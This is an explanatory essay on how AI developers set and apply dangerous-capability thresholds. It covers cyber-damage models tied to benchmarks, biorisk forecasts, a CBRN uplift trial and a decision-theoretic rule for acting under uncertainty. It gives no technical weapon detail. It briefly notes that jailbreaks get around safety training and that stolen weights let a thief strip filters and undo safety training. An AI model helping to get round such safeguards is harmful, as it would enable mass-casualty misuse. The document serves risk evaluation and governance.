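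### From benchmark scores to damage

Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The factors multiply, so if AI raised each by 20%, expected damage would roughly double, though someone who looked at only one factor might see little to worry about. The formula also includes extra attempts, which U(a) omits.

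Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If AI raises the chance of completing one step from 90% to 99%, the whole attack becomes only a tenth more likely to work, but an increase from 10% to 50% makes it five times as likely to work.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a time when AI gave attackers little help, using threat reports, case studies and expert review. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For a given benchmark task, an expert imagines attackers whose AI can solve it and every easier one, then estimates how a factor would change. The calculation uses the hardest task a model can solve in a single attempt,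 so weak elicitation tends to make the estimate of damage too low. The damage the experts expect also depends on what they believe about real attackers.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave a best guess and a range for each factor, discussed their reasons and revised their figures. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers. A computer then drew values at random from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible damage.

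With the models available in October 2025, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most, in relative terms, for phishing by amateurs, although neither benchmark tests phishing. Estimated damage fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but part of the fall comes from the method. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, but the simulated experts gave narrower ranges. Removing the highest values lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

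In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts also became less certain as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the forecasts are least certain for the abilities that a safety margin is supposed to cover. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts find exactly where they disagree.

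### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts of biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

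The experts' answers, taken literally, imply that the risk is now five times their baseline. But people who thought this ability was five years away may have imagined a system that was also better at everything else. The test measures a model working alone, and when Hong and colleagues gave novices in a laboratory access to models from mid-2025, the novices finished the core tasks at no higher rate than the control group.

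The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 77 forecasters before that laboratory result came out, and 65 of them answered again afterwards. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found the fivefold uplift they imagined. The medians don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

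The experts in the 2025 study also forecast the effect of safeguards. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their model weights private and protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk, although an AI developer controls only some of them.

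*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the harm implied by one result that an uplift trial could produce. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and also helped them write satisfactory attack plans, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $100 billion and compares with the level of harm that OpenAI's framework calls severe. The average reflects a small chance of an enormous disaster, and in most years nothing would happen.

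Eleven reviewers gave a similar median estimate, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. But Righetti's 90% range for average annual deaths after the rise is 1,200 to 305,000. The estimate also assumes that the share of these graduates who would try to make a virus doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and no capability evaluation or uplift trial measures that share.

### A test for material uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), by researchers from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, defines the trial result that should count as crossing a threshold. The researchers applied this definition in a trial of an unreleased model with 527 participants who had little or no training in the relevant science. Participants spent a day writing a plan for an imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used the model and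 another used only internet search. A third planned without the model, then revised the same plan with it on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

The design separates generative uplift, the improvement in plans that people write from scratch with the model, from revisionist uplift, the improvement in plans they have already written. Uplift is material if at least one of the experts' measures, such as technical accuracy, passes two tests in both comparisons. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures, and it must be at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100, an average gain of 8 points would not count, even if it were statistically significant.

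Requiring both comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real uplift easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time. A model might also help people start a plan much more than it helps them improve one. The researchers judged uplift to be material only for radiological plans. In describing that result they stress generative uplift, although their rule requires both kinds.

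They also set a lower threshold for the quality of the model's instructions. The model met it if experts rated at least 10% of a sample as equal to teaching by someone with a doctorate. It did so for all four types of weapon, with 19% to 69% of the sample rated at that level. An evaluator who looked only at what the model could explain would therefore have found reason to act on all four types, while the comparison between people gave reason to act on one.

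A third criterion is the absolute quality of the plans. Experts estimated how likely each plan was to end in the use of a weapon, and the researchers compared the average with the share of known historical plots that got that far. That share was 7% for radiological plots (3 of 42) and 55% for chemical plots (214 of 387). The radiological plans averaged 23% and crossed the threshold, while the chemical plans averaged 11% and did not. The threshold is therefore easiest to cross for the kinds of attack that have most often failed. Three successful radiological plots are also very few to base a threshold on, and experts' opinions of a written plan may not be comparable with police records.

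Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated its filters. It reports that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when the researchers repeated the test. This result supports offering the model as a hosted service, but it is weaker evidence about what someone could do with stolen weights, because a thief can leave out the filters and try to undo the training.

The trial also excluded people with substantial training. The researchers' stronger reason was that most company thresholds concern whether a model gives a dangerous ability to people who lacked it. The trial therefore matches those thresholds but does not measure how much experts gain. The researchers' other reason was that trained people could already plan such attacks, so including them would have inflated the measured effect, but a control group of equally skilled people would account for that existing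 ability.

### Where to draw the line

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends conservative thresholds with a margin of safety, which would trigger action on less evidence than the Amazon trial required. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, it suggests a threshold halfway to human-expert level. If an expert solves 70 tasks in the invented example, the threshold would be 35, and the model had already passed it at release with 45.

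A developer's decision can reverse depending on whether it compares the threshold with the average uplift in a trial or with the upper end of the range that the trial can't exclude. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the average was slightly below zero, but the upper end was about 10 percentage points above the control group's success rate. That is roughly the increase in Righetti's scenario, though the tasks and participants differed. A developer using the average would see no reason to act. If the range includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample to narrow it.

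They want small gains to prompt more testing and early work on safeguards. They do not want developers to treat every measurable gain as intolerable, because that would punish developers for building sensitive tests. Their example of a gain that is detectable but less than significant is a 10% increase on a single measure such as accuracy. In the Amazon trial, a gain of 10% of the scale on a single measure counts as material. The two percentages are calculated differently, but people who agree that a model provides some uplift could evidently still disagree about whether it is enough to act on.

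### Four rules for the invented model

In the invented example, the model solves 45 of 100 tasks at release, while novices solve 6 without it and 18 with it. Suppose four developers each apply a different rule at release:

| Act if... | Result at release | Act? |
|---|---|---|
| the score reaches 50 | 45 | No |
| the score plus a margin of 15 reaches 50 | 60 | Yes |
| the model at least doubles novices' success | 6 to 18, a factor of 3 | Yes |
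| novices with the model reach 25 | 18 | No |

One score-based rule and one uplift-based rule both trigger action, so neither reading is always more cautious. The developer who waits for a score of 50 acts only once testers have shown that the model crossed the threshold. The developer with the margin acts unless the score is low enough to leave room for higher scores from later methods. That margin has the same effect as a threshold of 35, so how cautious the rule is depends entirely on the numbers someone chose.

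The uplift rules can give different results because one measures a ratio and the other a level. If a model raised novices from completing 1 task in 100 to completing 2, it would trigger the ratio rule by doubling their success, although they would still fail 98 tasks. If it raised them from 20 to 30, it would trigger only the level rule. The ratio indicates how much difference the model makes, whereas the level is closer to measuring how many people could succeed. An evaluator who cares about total harm needs both, along with an estimate of how many people would try.

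When the new scaffold raises the score to 60 a year later, the first rule also triggers, but applying the uplift rules requires a new trial.

### How sure a developer should be before acting

Developers usually have to decide before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Let p be the probability that it has. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly, for example by adding safeguards that block legitimate users. Let L be the net loss from failing to act on a model that has crossed, after subtracting what the developer saved by doing nothing. Compared with the right decision in each case, the losses are:

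| | Model has crossed | Model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer acts | 0 | C |
| Developer doesn't act | L | 0 |

Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected loss of p × L. Acting is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the developer should act when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If C is 1 and L is 20, this is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. With these values, a developer should act even if it is 95% sure that the model has not crossed the threshold. This supports acting on a finding of "cannot rule out", as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

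L also depends on how well the safeguards work. If a model that has crossed would cause harm H, and safeguards prevent a share s of it, then L is s × H − C, and the rule becomes

p > C ÷ (s × H)

With a harm of 25 and safeguards that prevent 84% of it, s × H is 21, which gives the same 4.8% threshold. If the safeguards prevented only 42%, the developer would need to be about 9.5% sure before adding them. Weak safeguards are therefore a reason to look for a better response, such as withholding the model. A more expensive response also needs stronger evidence, so the same test result can justify closer monitoring without justifying a halt. If withholding the model cost 10 and the net loss from failing to do so were still 20, the developer would need to be 33% sure.

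Evidence about elicitation mainly affects p, and evidence about attackers mainly affects H and s. If criminals can already get the same help from a free open-weight model, one developer's safeguards prevent very little harm, even if the total harm is large. Righetti's $100 billion figure is for a world where attackers have the ability from any source, so no single developer can use the whole amount as its own H.

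The rule can also explain the size of a safety margin. Suppose testers expect better methods to add 5 tasks to the model's score before the next decision, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 tasks. A bell curve has 4.8% of its area beyond 1.67 standard deviations above the average, so to keep the chance of a crossing below 4.8%, they need a margin of 5 + 1.67 × 6, or about 15 tasks. If L were 4, the threshold probability would be 20% and the margin about 10 tasks, while an L of 99 would give a probability of 1% and a margin of about 19. Two developers with the same forecast could therefore choose different margins because they disagree about the harm.

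Real gains may not follow a bell curve, since one new scaffold can raise a score suddenly. The rule also treats harm as beginning at the threshold, while in the models of Murray and colleagues harm increases gradually with capability. The rule is most useful for checking whether the amount of evidence a developer demands before acting matches its stated concern about an outcome.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

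The probability p has to cover the whole period in which the developer cannot reverse its decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone finds a method that takes a model past the threshold. If the developer hosts the model, retests it every three months and can add safeguards immediately, it needs to consider only the next three months. The chance of crossing the threshold in that time is 1 − 0.9^0.25, or 2.6%, which is below 4.8%. The developer can wait for the next test, provided the ratio of C to L is the same for three months as for a year.

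If the developer publishes the weights and people use the model for five years, a 10% annual chance becomes 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The evidence about the model is the same whether or not the developer publishes, but publication turns a good reason to wait into a strong reason to act first. If the developer delays publication, it can still publish later, when it knows more. A comparison that counts only today's costs and losses leaves out the value of that option.

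Theft of a model's weights has much the same effect as publication, except that the developer doesn't choose the date. The risk of theft also reduces the share of harm that filters on a hosted service can prevent. Because the weights have to be protected before anyone steals them, a developer deciding how well to protect a model should consider what people might get out of it for as long as the weights remain useful, even if it tests the hosted version every month. Raman and colleagues go further and recommend that some thresholds ignore safeguards altogether, because in early 2025 they considered almost all safeguards unreliable.

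Slow safeguards also lengthen the period a developer has to consider. If it tests every three months but needs six more to build its safeguards, that period is nine months, and the chance of a crossing is 7.6%. It should start building now, although a developer with safeguards ready could reasonably wait. With these figures, waiting is reasonable only if the time between tests and the time needed to respond add up to less than about five and a half months. One benefit of preparing safeguards in advance, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, is that later tests become more useful.

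### When testing again can replace a margin

Scheduled tests can replace a margin when the developer still controls the model and can respond in time, and when the tests are good enough to detect the change. In the mathematical model of Bova and colleagues, weak tests detect some threshold crossings late and miss others. More frequent testing reduces the delay, but repeating a weak test may produce the same low estimate every time.

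If a quarterly test has only a 50% chance of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold, detection will take two tests on average, which adds three months to the delay. In the invented example, that alone would push the total past five and a half months. Repeated tests may also fail for the same reason, such as a broken tool, which would make the delay even longer. Testing more often would not cover methods that a state keeps secret.

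A schedule is also a poor substitute for a margin when one incident could cause most of the harm. A developer that discovers after two months that its model helps people commit fraud can still prevent most of the fraud that would have followed, but if the model has already helped someone start an epidemic, new safeguards can only prevent another one. The net loss L is larger for the epidemic, so the developer should act at a lower probability.

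### No ceiling, and no lasting estimate

One objection to the lower-bound reading is that it would justify acting on any model. No test can rule out every future method, so a developer that waits for proof of safety would never release anything. The decision rule partly addresses this objection because it uses a probability. An untested method matters if someone has a realistic chance of finding it in time to cause harm, and for a weak model with a low score that chance may be far below 4.8%.

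But someone has to estimate the chance, and a track record is of limited help. Suppose a developer had cleared several comparable models and later found that none had crossed. It would need about 62 such clearances to be 95% confident that fewer than 4.8% are wrong, and about 3,000 if the possible loss were large enough to lower the threshold to 0.1%. The objection therefore has some force for the worst imaginable harms, because no realistic amount of testing can show that the error rate is that low. A developer would have to rely on an argument about why the model can't cause the harm, such as a physical step it doesn't help with.

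The realistic-uplift reading has the opposite weakness, because its estimates go out of date as attackers' tools improve. The Amazon researchers expect their scores and thresholds to need recalibration as models improve, and the forecasters who did not expect expert-level virology answers until after 2030 were wrong within months. A developer can set an expiry date for each trial's results and agree in advance to repeat the trial if a much better scaffold or open-weight model appears. These steps are useful only if the developer can still change the decision the trial supported.

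The ratio rule can also miss a large cumulative gain if each trial compares a new model with the one before it. Suppose successive models raise novices' success from 6 tasks to 9, 13, 19 and then 28. No model doubles novices' success, so the rule never triggers, although novices end up solving more than four times as many tasks as at the start. Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a slippery slope, especially for open-weight models, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. With a fixed baseline of 6, the second model would trigger the ratio rule. The rule based on a level of 25 would trigger only at the fourth.
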